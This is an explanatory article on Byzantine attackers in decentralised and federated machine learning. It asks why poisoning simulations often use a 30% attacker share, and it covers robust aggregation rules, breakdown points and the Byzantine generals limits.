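# The thirty per cent Byzantine share in decentralised learning, and how poisoning damage grows with the number of attackers

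## How decentralised training works and how a node can poison it

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers without pooling their data or using a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data, trains its own copy of the model and exchanges the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with a few other nodes. This keeps raw data private and means that no single machine's failure would stop the system. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) calls any system decentralised if the data stay with the participants, but *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) reserves the term for systems without a server, which is the narrower and more useful sense.

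Without a server, a dishonest participant communicates directly with its neighbours. To study this, researchers simulate networks of n nodes, of which f are Byzantine, meaning free to send or train on anything. They often stop at a Byzantine share f/n of 30%. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) sets its worst case at f = 0.3n in a parenthesis and gives no reason. Why do simulations often stop there, and does doubling the number of attackers double the damage?

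### One round of gossip learning

The simulations of Pham and colleagues use gossip learning, which Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011) proposed in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* for peer-to-peer networks where each node might hold a single record, such as one user's profile. At fixed intervals, each node sends a copy of its latest model to a random peer. When a node receives a model, it merges it with the one it received just before, updates the result with a training step on its own data, and stores that as its latest model. Nodes do not wait for one another, and lost or late messages do little harm.

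In later versions, a node merges the model it receives with its own current model, as in the algorithm that *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes. If the node's value for some parameter is 2 and a neighbour sends 4, a plain average gives 3. Training on local data may then move the value to 3.2, which the node sends to the next neighbour.

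The order of the steps and the weight given to neighbours' models differ between protocols. In *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), each node trains its model, then mixes it with its neighbours' models. The parameter β is the weight given to the mean of the neighbours' models, so the node keeps its own model at β = 0 and replaces it with that mean at β = 1. On a ring, where each node has two neighbours, each neighbour's model has a weight of 1/8 at β = 0.25 and 1/2 at β = 1, whether or not it is poisoned.

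In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many clients, averages their updates into one new model and sends that back. The server can compare all the updates, and every client starts the next round from the same model. In gossip learning, a node receives only what its neighbours send, and models differ from node to node.

### What a Byzantine node can do

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals besieging a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them are traitors. No procedure works unless fewer than a third of the generals are traitors, and the same limit recurs in proofs about learning. A Byzantine node may behave arbitrarily, collude with other Byzantine nodes and send different messages to different neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, also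 assume that it knows the whole network, every other node's values and the update rule. They contrast it with a "malicious" node, which has the same knowledge but must send all its neighbours the same value. The basic gossip learning protocol doesn't enforce that restriction, because nodes exchange messages in pairs.

Actual attacks use far less than this freedom allows. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a node's training data but otherwise follows the protocol, so the node's messages still come from real training. In model poisoning, the attacker directly sends manipulated parameters, which can take any value. Both methods can be used for untargeted attacks, which lower the model's accuracy in general, or for backdoors, which make the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen mark.

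Pham and colleagues combine data poisoning with a backdoor in models trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each Byzantine node stamps a nine-pixel pattern on 20% of its 250 images and relabels those images as zero. The aim is for honest nodes' models to classify any stamped digit as zero and unstamped digits correctly. With 30 Byzantine nodes among 100, 1,500 of the 25,000 images are tampered with, or 6% of the data.

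### Why one false value can move an average anywhere

Suppose a node combines five values for one parameter, and honest training would have produced 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An attacker takes over the nodes with the values 6, 5 and 4, one at a time and in that order, and sends 100 from each. The trimmed mean in the table discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.

| False values among the five | Average of the honest values | Plain average of all five | Median | Trimmed mean |
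|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 22.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 41.8 | 4 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 61 | 100 | 67.7 |

Under the plain average, the error is 19.3 with one attacker, 38.8 with two and 58.5 with three, so doubling the attackers roughly doubles the error. But the 100 was arbitrary. An attacker who knows that the four honest values add up to 14 can set the average to any value v by sending 5v − 14. Sending 236, for example, makes the average 50. Yang and colleagues describe the same attack on federated training, where one client that knows the sum of the honest updates can dictate the server's next step. Unequal weights do not help, because *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of the contributions withstands even one Byzantine participant.

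One false value, however extreme, cannot push the median outside the interval from 3 to 4, and two cannot push it outside the range of the three remaining honest values. With three, the attacker holds the majority and can set the median to any value. The trimmed mean fails at two, because this version removes only one value at each end and the second 100 remains. Formulas that limit the effect of a few bad contributions are called robust aggregation rules. A rule's breakdown point is the adversarial share at and above which no bound on its error can be guaranteed. For the median of a large set of numbers, it is one half. So even with five numbers, the effect of doubling the attackers depends on the rule and on how close their original share was to its breakdown point.

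A model has thousands or billions of parameters, and the simplest robust rules treat each one separately. This works less well than it does for a single number. Liu and colleagues give an example with three honest nodes and one Byzantine node, in which each honest node holds three probabilities that add up to one. These could be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). If the nodes repeatedly trim extreme values coordinate by coordinate, they can end up agreeing on (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each entry lies within the honest range, but the entries add up to 0.3, whereas those of any weighted average of the honest vectors would add up to one.

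In a network without a server, false values also spread from node to node. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that under plain averaging one Byzantine node can add any chosen quantity to the model of an honest node several links away, in as many rounds as there are links. Each averaging step dilutes the quantity, so the attacker must first multiply it by the number of neighbours plus one, once for each honest node on the path, including the target. With two links and four neighbours per node, the factor is 5 × 5 = 25. Such large values are easy to spot, but the attacker can avoid them by sending the same ordinary value in every round. Yang and colleagues note that all the other nodes then drift towards this value until they agree on it. That result holds for nodes that only average, whereas in training each honest node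 also takes steps on its own data, which pull its model back.

All of this concerns model poisoning. An attacker who poisons only the data cannot choose the numbers a node sends. This probably largely explains why most of the networks Pham and colleagues simulated still learnt to read clean digits with 30% Byzantine nodes and no robust rule.

### Number, network share and local share

A statement such as "the system tolerates 30%" can refer to the share of Byzantine nodes in the whole network or among one node's neighbours. The network share is f/n, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes and n is the total number of nodes. An honest node receives updates only from its neighbours, so its exposure depends on the local share, the fraction of those neighbours that are Byzantine. In *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) distinguish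 a bound on the attackers in the whole network from a bound on those in any one neighbourhood. They point out that a neighbourhood bound does not limit the total, since many attackers may have no honest neighbours. Their 2013 paper uses a fraction instead of a count, because two bad neighbours out of four have more influence than two out of twenty.

The adversarial share of a network can be much higher than the local share, the fraction of an honest node's neighbours that are Byzantine. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) gives an example with three groups of equal size, one of them entirely Byzantine. Every node is linked to all the others in its group and to a fixed number of nodes in each of the other two. With groups of four and one link to each other group, n = 12 and f = 4, so the adversarial share is 33%, but only one of each honest node's five neighbours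 is Byzantine, a local share of 20%. With groups of ten, the adversarial share is still 33%, but the local share falls to 1 in 11, or 9%. The paper proves that even when the local share is low, no algorithm is robust on these networks if the honest nodes do not know which group is Byzantine. The local share therefore misses something about the shape of the graph. A common measure of that shape is algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix (which has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link). It is higher for better-connected graphs. For six nodes, it is 1 if they form a ring and 6 if they are all linked to one another.

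If one of the six nodes in the ring is Byzantine, the Byzantine share is 17% overall. The local share is 50% for the two nodes next to it, because it is one of their two neighbours, and zero for the other three.

The effect of a 30% Byzantine share therefore depends heavily on where the attackers are in the network. Proofs often allow for the worst arrangement. *ByRDiE* (2017), which presents a decentralised training algorithm, guards against all the Byzantine nodes being neighbours of the same honest node, and acknowledges that this places stringent demands on the network. Simulations can instead choose the Byzantine nodes at random. Pham and colleagues do so in some runs, and in others they choose the nodes with the most neighbours first.

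Even when attackers are placed at random, some honest nodes have a larger share of Byzantine neighbours than others. Suppose each node has ten neighbours drawn at random from a very large network. If 15% of the network is Byzantine, about 1% of honest nodes will have at least five Byzantine neighbours. If 30% is Byzantine, about 15% will. Doubling the share of attackers therefore increases the share of honest nodes in this position about fifteenfold, which is one reason to doubt that damage must grow in proportion to the number of attackers.

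Where nodes keep choosing new peers, attackers can also influence the choice. *BASALT* (2021), which proposes a protocol for picking peers in large open networks, reports simulations with 10,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine in the standard setting. Its protocol kept the Byzantine share of honest nodes' peers close to the best achievable. Under Brahms, an older protocol, that share rose as the attack grew stronger, and when nodes drew new samples at a high rate, Byzantine peers filled the honest nodes' lists completely, despite making up only 10% of the network.

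### How researchers measure the damage

The most common measure is attack impact, which is how many percentage points of test accuracy the model loses under attack. Test accuracy is the share of fresh, untampered examples that the model classifies correctly. For a backdoor, researchers use the success rate, the share of marked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intended. Pham and colleagues measure both on each honest node and average the results. They remove true zeros from the marked images because classifying a marked zero as a zero is not a mistake.

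Proofs mostly use a distance instead. Let x̄ be the average of the honest nodes' models and A the output of the aggregation rule. Under one of the definitions that Liu and colleagues collect, a rule is robust if the expected value of ‖A − x̄‖² never exceeds κ times the average squared distance of the honest models from x̄, where κ is a constant specific to the rule. In the table above, with one false value, the honest numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an average squared distance of 1.25 from their mean. The median misses that mean by 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, which gives a ratio of 0.2. With two false values the ratio is 1.5, although the error only doubles, from 0.5 to 1. The definition also shows why heterogeneity, the degree to which honest nodes hold differently distributed data, matters so much in this field. The further apart the honest models lie, the larger the error that even a robust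 rule may make.

The same attack can look minor on one of these measures and severe on another. In most of the runs by Pham and colleagues with randomly placed attackers, accuracy on clean digits stayed close to that of a network without attackers. On marked digits, the models made 10 to 20 times as many of the intended errors as before. Even so, the attack's success rate was between 10% and 20%, so at least four in five marked digits did not receive the attacker's label.

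Distance from the honest average can also mislead, because a small distance can accompany a large loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that two updates can lie close together and perform very differently, and that the more sophisticated attacks exploit this by sending harmful updates that no distance test can tell from honest ones. Averaging any measure over all honest nodes can also hide the worst cases. On the six-node ring, the average would combine two nodes with a local share of one half and three that have no Byzantine neighbour.

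## What shares of attackers published simulations use, and why

Researchers who simulate poisoning have no common standard for how many attackers to include. Among ten studies from 2020 to 2026, the most common share of attackers is 20%, and the highest share each study tested ranges from 10% to 95%. The ten studies are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each choice is across the field. Only three of them simulate networks without a server.

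### The shares in ten studies

Pham and colleagues use their worst case, f = 0.3n, in most runs, with 30 Byzantine nodes among 100 or 45 among 150. They vary the number in only one set-up, a network of 150 nodes in which a few nodes have very many neighbours and each node has a 20% chance of being online in any round. The plot's legend lists 0, 5, 15, 20, 40 and 45 Byzantine nodes, with nothing between 13% and 27% of the network, but the caption also lists 25 (17%).

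In *GRANITE*, Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) propose a defence for gossip learning in networks whose links keep changing. They report that training converges "with up to 30% Byzantine nodes". They tested only 10% and 30%, although their definition of a resilient algorithm allows any share up to one half. The 30% is therefore the highest share they tested, and the experiments do not show whether the method would fail above it.

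In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) also test attacker shares up to 30%, starting at 1%. They study federated learning with attackers who never communicate with one another. Their default share is 20%, as in *FLTrust* (2020), a defence for federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) uses the same default for networks without a server, usually with 4 Byzantine nodes among 20. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) uses 20% on one dataset and 10% on another.

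A few studies test much higher shares. *FLTrust* goes up to 95%, which is possible because the server compares every client's update with one it computes from its own small dataset, so it doesn't need most clients to be honest. *FedSV* (2025), which rates clients by their contribution to the model, tests shares up to 50%. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead limit attackers to between 1% and 10% of clients.

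The remaining two studies, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) and *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), examine how other researchers test defences. Both use 20% attackers in their own experiments.

| Study | Set-up | Byzantine share | Reason given with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Gossip learning, 100 or 150 nodes | 30% in most runs; 3% to 30% in one network | None ("in the worst case") |
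| Belal and colleagues | Gossip learning, 300 nodes | 10% and 30% | None |
| *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* | No server, 20 or 30 nodes | 20% by default | None |
| Mouri and colleagues | Server, from tens of clients to 50,000 | 20% by default; 1% to 30% on MNIST | Cites earlier work for the view that attacks need about 20% |
| *FLTrust* | Server | 20% by default; 0% to 95% in one comparison | None |
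| *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* | Server, 150 clients | 20% or 10%, depending on the dataset | None |
| *FedSV* | Server | Up to 50% | None |
| Khan and colleagues, 2023 | Server | 20% | "we follow prior defense works" |
| Khan and colleagues, 2025 | Server, mostly 100 or 300 clients | 20% | "a common benchmark in prior studies" |
| Chen and colleagues | Server, 100 clients, 10 drawn per round | 1% to 10% | Compromising many devices is costly |

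### Possible reasons for 30%

The three studies that stop at 30% don't explain the figure where they introduce it. The most obvious explanation is that 30% is the largest multiple of ten below one third, the limit in the Byzantine generals problem. This is an inference, and it fits the two gossip-learning studies only loosely. The algorithm that Pham and colleagues attack has no guarantee against Byzantine nodes, so one third is not a threshold for it, and Belal and colleagues place the limit at one half.

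Simulations may also use 30% because it leaves an honest majority with some margin. Some aggregation rules stop working when half the clients are attackers. *FLTrust* notes that the trimmed mean removes twice as many updates as there are attackers. With 100 clients, it averages 40 updates if 30 clients are attackers and 10 if 45 are, and it has none left if 50 are. In a network without a server, the margin also has to allow for some nodes having more Byzantine neighbours than others by chance. If each node has 20 randomly drawn neighbours, about 5% of honest nodes have at least ten Byzantine neighbours when the overall share is 30%, and about 24% do when it is 40%.

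In *GRANITE*, each node has 20 neighbours and estimates the Byzantine share among them. It uses that estimate to calculate how many models to filter out, so that the chance of having more Byzantine neighbours than this stays below a chosen limit. With Belal and colleagues' example limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 12 models at an estimated share of 10% and 19.2 at 30%. A node can filter out at most 19, because it has to keep one. With 20 neighbours, a higher share would therefore take the method outside its own guarantee. That would be a practical reason to stop at 30%, although *GRANITE* does not give it.

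Khan and colleagues kept the share of attackers at 20% in 2025 so that others could compare their results with earlier ones. Mouri and colleagues claim that a successful attack typically requires control of about 20% of clients. However, the two attack papers they cite are among those that Khan and colleagues list as sources of the 20% benchmark, so a common simulation setting may have been mistaken for a requirement.

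The precedent for the 30% share used by Pham and colleagues is less clear. They took their algorithm and one of their networks from earlier work on gossip learning, but they note that none of those papers considers attacks. The 30% must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from research on federated learning, where they found their backdoor attack.

The last explanation is that a high share serves as a stress test. Khan and colleagues wrote in a 2023 footnote that most papers on defences assume very high shares to show that the defence works "even in highly adversarial settings". In the same footnote, they call their own 20% share unreasonable in practice. Chen and colleagues find a different motive in papers on attacks, which is that many attacks need 20% to 50% of clients to be malicious to remain effective. Designers of defences and attacks therefore both have a reason to choose a high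 share, since it makes a defence that survives look stronger and an attack look more damaging.

The best-supported explanation for Pham and colleagues' choice is that they wanted a stress test, because they use the words "worst case". That explains why they chose a high share, but not why they chose 30% rather than 25% or 40%. They probably chose 30% because it was a convenient round number that felt safely below one third or one half.

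### Two meanings of "worst case"

In a proof, "worst case" usually refers to the behaviour of a given number of Byzantine nodes, and the result has to hold whatever those nodes do. Pham and colleagues use the term for the largest number of Byzantine nodes they consider, which is 0.3n.

Let D(a, f) be the damage that f Byzantine nodes do with attack a. The most damage f nodes can do is the maximum of D(a, f) over all possible attacks a. A simulation of one fixed attack a₀ with 30 Byzantine nodes among 100 measures only D(a₀, 30), which can be far smaller than the maximum for 30 nodes. A mild result at 30% therefore doesn't show that the system tolerates 30% Byzantine nodes under every possible attack, as a proof would require.

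The same share of attackers can do very different amounts of damage depending on the attack. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* compares several attacks by the same 4 Byzantine nodes out of 20, a 20% share. When honest nodes simply averaged the models they received and the attackers swapped labels in their training data, the worst-performing honest node misclassified 10% of MNIST digits, the same as with no attack. When the attackers instead sent models made of random noise, it misclassified 90%.

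Apart from the number of attackers, many conditions in the simulations by Pham and colleagues favour the honest nodes. Every node's data come from the same distribution, which the researchers call the "best case scenario" for gossip learning. The attackers poison only data, and in the runs where nodes disconnect, they are offline as often as everyone else. The researchers leave attackers who are always online to later work. Some runs make the best-connected nodes Byzantine, which is closer to the worst behaviour, but they still test only one attack.

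Belal and colleagues use "worst-case" in the behavioural sense when they analyse how nodes find new neighbours. They assume that every honest node starts out knowing every Byzantine node, but no honest nodes beyond its initial list. From this they derive an upper bound on the Byzantine share of a node's neighbours over time, which holds even if attackers can send unlimited messages. Their training experiments test two particular ways of poisoning a model. The "up to 30%" figure therefore rests on a worst-case analysis of how nodes find neighbours, but on only two examples of poisoning.

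Testing more attacks gives a better estimate of the worst case, but someone may still find a more damaging attack. The comparison with 4 attackers among 20 also includes an attacker who knows all the honest models and the aggregation rule, and uses this knowledge to adjust the false models. This is a much harder test than swapped labels.

The largest number of attackers is not always the most harmful. Mouri and colleagues tested a defence called FoolsGold with between 1% and 30% Byzantine clients. It performed poorly with few attackers, improved as their share rose, and then became less effective again at higher shares. Testing only a middling share would have shown FoolsGold at its best. With this defence, researchers need to test a range of shares to establish which one is the worst case.

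### What a single share hides

A single measurement at a Byzantine share of 30% doesn't show whether twice as many attackers do twice as much harm. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points at that share. The damage might have grown steadily, by 4 points for each 10-point rise in the share, so that halving the number of attackers would halve it. It might also have been zero up to a share of 25% and then risen steeply, in which case halving the number of attackers would remove it entirely.

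Testing a defence at two shares of attackers gives only a rough idea of where it fails. In tests by Belal and colleagues, a rival method with the strictest possible filter nearly matched *GRANITE* at 10% attackers and collapsed at 30%. The collapse could begin anywhere between the two, and a defence that fails at 12% is much less useful than one that fails at 28%.

The choice of share can also change which defence looks best. *FLTrust* reports that Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, had an error rate of 90% with only 10% Byzantine clients, under an attack aimed at that rule. The error rates of the median and the trimmed mean passed 85% when the share reached 40%. A study that tested only 40% would have found that all three rules failed, but missed that Krum had already failed at 10%.

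Pham and colleagues keep the Byzantine share at 30% in their networks of 100 and 150 nodes, so the number of Byzantine nodes rises from 30 to 45. Comparing these networks can help show whether the number of attackers matters when the share does not change. Only their set-up with six values of f shows the effect of a rising share in one network.

The share of attackers in a given round can also differ from their share of the whole population, because in large federated systems the server draws a new group of clients each round. *FedVal* (2023) shows how to calculate the chance of an unlucky draw. Suppose 10% of a very large population is Byzantine and the server draws 30 clients per round. The probability p that at least nine of them are Byzantine, a share of 30% or more, is about 0.2%. The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is about 18% for 100 rounds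 and 87% for 1,000. A defence for a system with 10% attackers may therefore need to withstand an occasional round with 30%, and a test at 30% is a sensible way to check this. However, a single bad round is much easier to recover from than attackers who hold that share throughout.

The reverse error is to fix the number of attackers in every round and treat their share of the round as their share of the population. Chen and colleagues consider a system in which the server randomly draws ten of 100 clients per round. The attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 for at least four of the ten to be Byzantine with 99% probability. An attacker who relied on random draws would therefore need to control far more than 40% of the population to reliably match an experiment that places four attackers in every round.

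The number of clients the server should draw each round also depends on the Byzantine share. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* considers 1,000 clients, 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success. It calculates that if about 20% of clients are Byzantine, drawing 200 per round is enough for training to converge with an error of the best achievable order. A simulation at one fixed share cannot show how quickly the required number grows with the share.

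In gossip learning, nodes keep changing neighbours, so the share of attackers each node faces varies by chance, much as it does when a server samples clients. Belal and colleagues point out that BASALT, the protocol they compare with their own, controls the Byzantine share of a node's neighbours only on average over many rounds. In sparse networks, the share often exceeds what the aggregation rule can handle. A simulation with 10% Byzantine nodes may therefore include rounds in which most of some nodes' neighbours are attackers.

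### What audits of evaluation practice have found

Several teams have reviewed how researchers test attacks and defences, all in federated learning. In 2023, Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences from the previous five years. They classified each by its training algorithm, its dataset, how it divides data among clients and the attacks it uses. They did not classify the papers by the attackers' share, which they discuss only in the footnote about their own 20%.

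Their results show how much the other choices matter when the share stays fixed. With 20% Byzantine clients and a trimmed mean as the defence, one attack reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST (handwritten characters sorted by writer), and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). About 30% of the papers they reviewed drew most of their conclusions from MNIST alone, and close to half gave all clients data from the same distribution, which makes false updates easier to recognise.

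Pham and colleagues also make both of these choices in their simulations, using only MNIST and giving every node similar data. They therefore test a large number of attackers on a dataset where poisoning tends to do little harm. The comparison is not exact, because Khan and colleagues measured an untargeted attack on a system with a server. Still, the small loss of accuracy on clean digits in gossip learning may be due as much to MNIST as to the network.

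The 2025 audit extends the list to six common faults. One is reporting only an average over all clients; just 4% of the 50 papers reviewed measured clients separately. Another is testing only small systems in which every client takes part in every round. In discussing this second fault, Khan and colleagues observe that cost may limit real attackers to a very low share. They don't list using a single fixed share as a fault, but they mention that the studies they took the 20% benchmark from also varied the share.

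Chen and colleagues count high Byzantine shares among the assumptions that exaggerate the danger of poisoning, along with attackers who take part in every round and who can see honest clients' updates. They also object to judging an attack by the final round alone, because its success can fluctuate from round to round. They propose averaging its success over the last 10% of rounds and reporting the variation. Mouri and colleagues average over the same period when they calculate attack impact.

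*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, found severe inconsistencies between the settings of different studies, so it is risky to plot a curve by combining one paper's result at 10% attackers with another's at 30%. It also found errors in the published code of several attacks that made those attacks appear more successful than they were.

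## Proofs of how many Byzantine nodes can be tolerated

The share of Byzantine nodes that a system can provably withstand depends mainly on whether it has a trusted server, how the network links the honest nodes and how similar their data are. A 30% share is just below the limit of one third, which comes from the problem of getting nodes to agree, rather than from learning. With a trusted server, the limit rises to one half. Some poorly connected networks cannot withstand even one Byzantine node.

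### The Byzantine generals and the limit of one third

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that n generals can agree on a plan despite f traitors only if n is greater than 3f. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. Messages always arrive and the receiver knows who sent them, but a traitor can write whatever he likes in his own messages.

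Suppose there are three generals and the commander is loyal. He orders an attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because his loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander orders him to. So no procedure can prevent the two loyal lieutenants from acting differently when the commander is a traitor.

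The result extends to larger groups. If 30 generals could withstand ten traitors, three generals could each simulate ten of them. One traitor among the three would control only ten simulated generals, so the three could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments of this kind often go wrong. The general impossibility result, which Lamport credits to Shostak, is in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) by Pease, Shostak and Lamport.

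Four generals can withstand one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal, the traitor can falsify only one of the three. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

In training, honest nodes' models only need to be close to one another, not identical. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement has the same limit as exact agreement for the generals: more than two thirds must be loyal even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

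### What signed messages change

The three-general argument depends on lieutenant 1 not knowing what the commander told lieutenant 2. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing them, and then both follow a rule they agreed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues give a solution using signed messages that works for any number of traitors.

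Even with signatures, a network may not learn well with 90% Byzantine nodes. Signatures ensure that all honest nodes see the same messages, but a Byzantine node can still sign a poisoned model. The honest nodes have to decide which models to use, and if they do so by majority, most of the nodes must be honest. This may be why Lamport's later comment on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as a sufficient number of processors with signatures, which corresponds to a limit of one half.

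Signatures are also hard to use in a network where nodes know only their neighbours. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that every node would need a unique identifier known to all the others, and that the number of messages would grow with the square of the number of nodes.

### Why a trusted server raises the limit to one half

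A trusted server also prevents Byzantine nodes from sending conflicting messages to different honest nodes. A Byzantine client can still send the server false information, but the server sends the same model to all honest clients.

The limit then follows from a simpler argument. Suppose 100 clients each report a number, and 50 report 0 while the other 50 report 1. The correct answer is 0 if the first 50 are honest and 1 if the others are. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so in at least one of them its answer is wrong by 0.5 or more. The attackers could also have reported a million instead of 1, so the error has no upper bound. With only 49 Byzantine clients, the median always lies within the range of the honest values.

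Yang and colleagues describe similar limits for detection, where each node reports one of several hypotheses as true. With two hypotheses, the server can do no better than guess once half the nodes are Byzantine. In one setting with Q hypotheses, this threshold is (Q − 1)/Q, or 75% for four. The higher thresholds do not apply to training, because keeping a model's error bounded is a much stronger requirement than doing better than guessing.

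The limit of one half also assumes that the server has no evidence except the clients' reports, so it does not apply to *FLTrust*.

### How different data lower the limit

In the example with 100 clients, all honest clients reported the same number. When honest clients hold different data, Byzantine clients can pose as honest clients with unusual data, and the limit falls below one half.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) measures heterogeneity by comparing gradients, which describe how each node's data would change the model. If g is the average of the honest gradients, their average squared distance from g may be at most G² + B²‖g‖², where G and B are constants. Earlier proofs of robustness assumed B = 0, so the gradients could differ only by a fixed amount. Even simple linear regression breaks that assumption. Suppose a model predicts θx, one node holds the point (1, 0) and another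 holds (2, 0). Their gradients for the squared error are θ and 4θ, so the gap between them grows without limit as θ moves away from zero. The average squared distance from their mean is 2.25θ² and the squared mean is 6.25θ², so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 0.6.

With a server, the Byzantine share must then stay below 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half at B = 0, 42% at B = 0.6, one third at B = 1 and one sixth at B = 2. It matches the generals' limit only at B = 1, by coincidence.

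An example with 30% attackers shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are honest and have data that favour one value of θ. Another 40 are honest, but their data favour no value, so their gradients are zero. The remaining 30 are Byzantine and imitate honest clients whose data favour the opposite value. The server cannot tell which group of 30 is honest, so no aggregation rule can guarantee a good result. If the first 30 clients have gradient h, the mean over all 70 honest clients is 3h/7. The average squared distance from that mean is 12h²/49, and the squared mean is 9h²/49. The ratio of the two is 4/3, so this situation is possible when B² is at least 4/3. At B² = 4/3, the formula gives 1/(2 + 4/3), which is exactly 30%.

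A server cannot provably withstand 30% attackers if the nodes' data differ enough to push B above about 1.15. In the simulations by Pham and colleagues, the data are similar, so B stays low.

### A condition for networks without a server

Without a server, Byzantine nodes can again send different values to different neighbours, and most pairs of nodes have no direct link. Lamport and colleagues extended their signature-free procedure to such networks, but to tolerate f Byzantine nodes, every node needs at least 3f neighbours, with separate paths from them to each of the other nodes. If each node has 20 neighbours, the procedure tolerates at most six Byzantine nodes in total, however large the network is, which is 2% of a network of 300. Lamport and colleagues mention a newer algorithm that needs fewer links.

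*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, instead limits the Byzantine neighbours of each honest node. Let b be the largest total weight of links to Byzantine neighbours at any honest node. If every link has a weight of 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has.

In this method, each honest node calculates the difference between each neighbour's model and its own. It adds up these differences with a rule that limits the effect of extreme ones, then moves its model by a fraction of the total. Robustly averaging the neighbours' models would be simpler, but in a sparse network it gives a biased estimate of the overall mean when nodes hold different data.

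Suppose that a node has the value 5, its four honest neighbours have 4, 6, 7 and 8, and its one Byzantine neighbour sends 2.1. The honest differences are −1, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The Byzantine difference is −2.9. With b = 1, there are two simple ways to limit its effect:

- The node can discard the largest difference, ignoring signs. This removes the honest 3 and keeps the false −2.9, so the total is −0.9.
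- The node can shorten every difference to at most the length of the second-largest, here 2.9. This changes the honest 3 to 2.9, so the total is 2.

If the node moved by a tenth of the total, it would reach 5.5 without the attacker, 5.2 with shortening (usually called clipping) and 4.91 with discarding. Discarding moves the node in the wrong direction because the attacker chose a value slightly less extreme than the most extreme honest one.

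The paper rates a rule by a number ρ, where lower is better. The squared error in the total must never exceed ρb times the sum of the squared honest differences. That sum is 15 in this example. The proofs give ρ = 2 for clipping, which allows a squared error of up to 30, and the actual squared error is 9. For discarding they give ρ = 4, which allows up to 60, and the actual squared error is 34.8.

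Gaucher and his co-authors call a method robust if one application of it brings the honest models closer, on average, to their original mean, whatever values they started with and whatever the Byzantine nodes send. They prove that this holds if

2ρb < μ,

where μ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, the network that remains after removing all Byzantine nodes and their links. To see why, let S be the sum of the squared differences across all links between honest nodes. Without attackers, one round with a small enough step size η reduces the total squared distance from the mean by at least ηS. The attackers can add back at most η(2ρb/μ)S. The honest nodes therefore make progress if 2ρb is less than μ. If the two are equal, the proof guarantees only that the distance does not grow. Even below the limit, the attackers' bias can build up over many rounds.

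### Three groups that honest nodes cannot tell apart

Conversely, the same paper proves that if 2b is at least μ, no method can be robust on every network with those values of b and μ. The proof uses the paper's network of three equal, tightly linked groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. Let k be the number of links each node has to each of the other two groups.

Suppose that all nodes in group 1 hold the model x, group 2 also reports x, and group 3 reports a different model, y. If group 3 is Byzantine, all the honest nodes agree on x. Their distance from the honest mean is zero and any change would increase it, so a robust method must leave them at x. If group 2 is Byzantine instead, the nodes in group 1 receive the same messages, so they must keep x in that case too.

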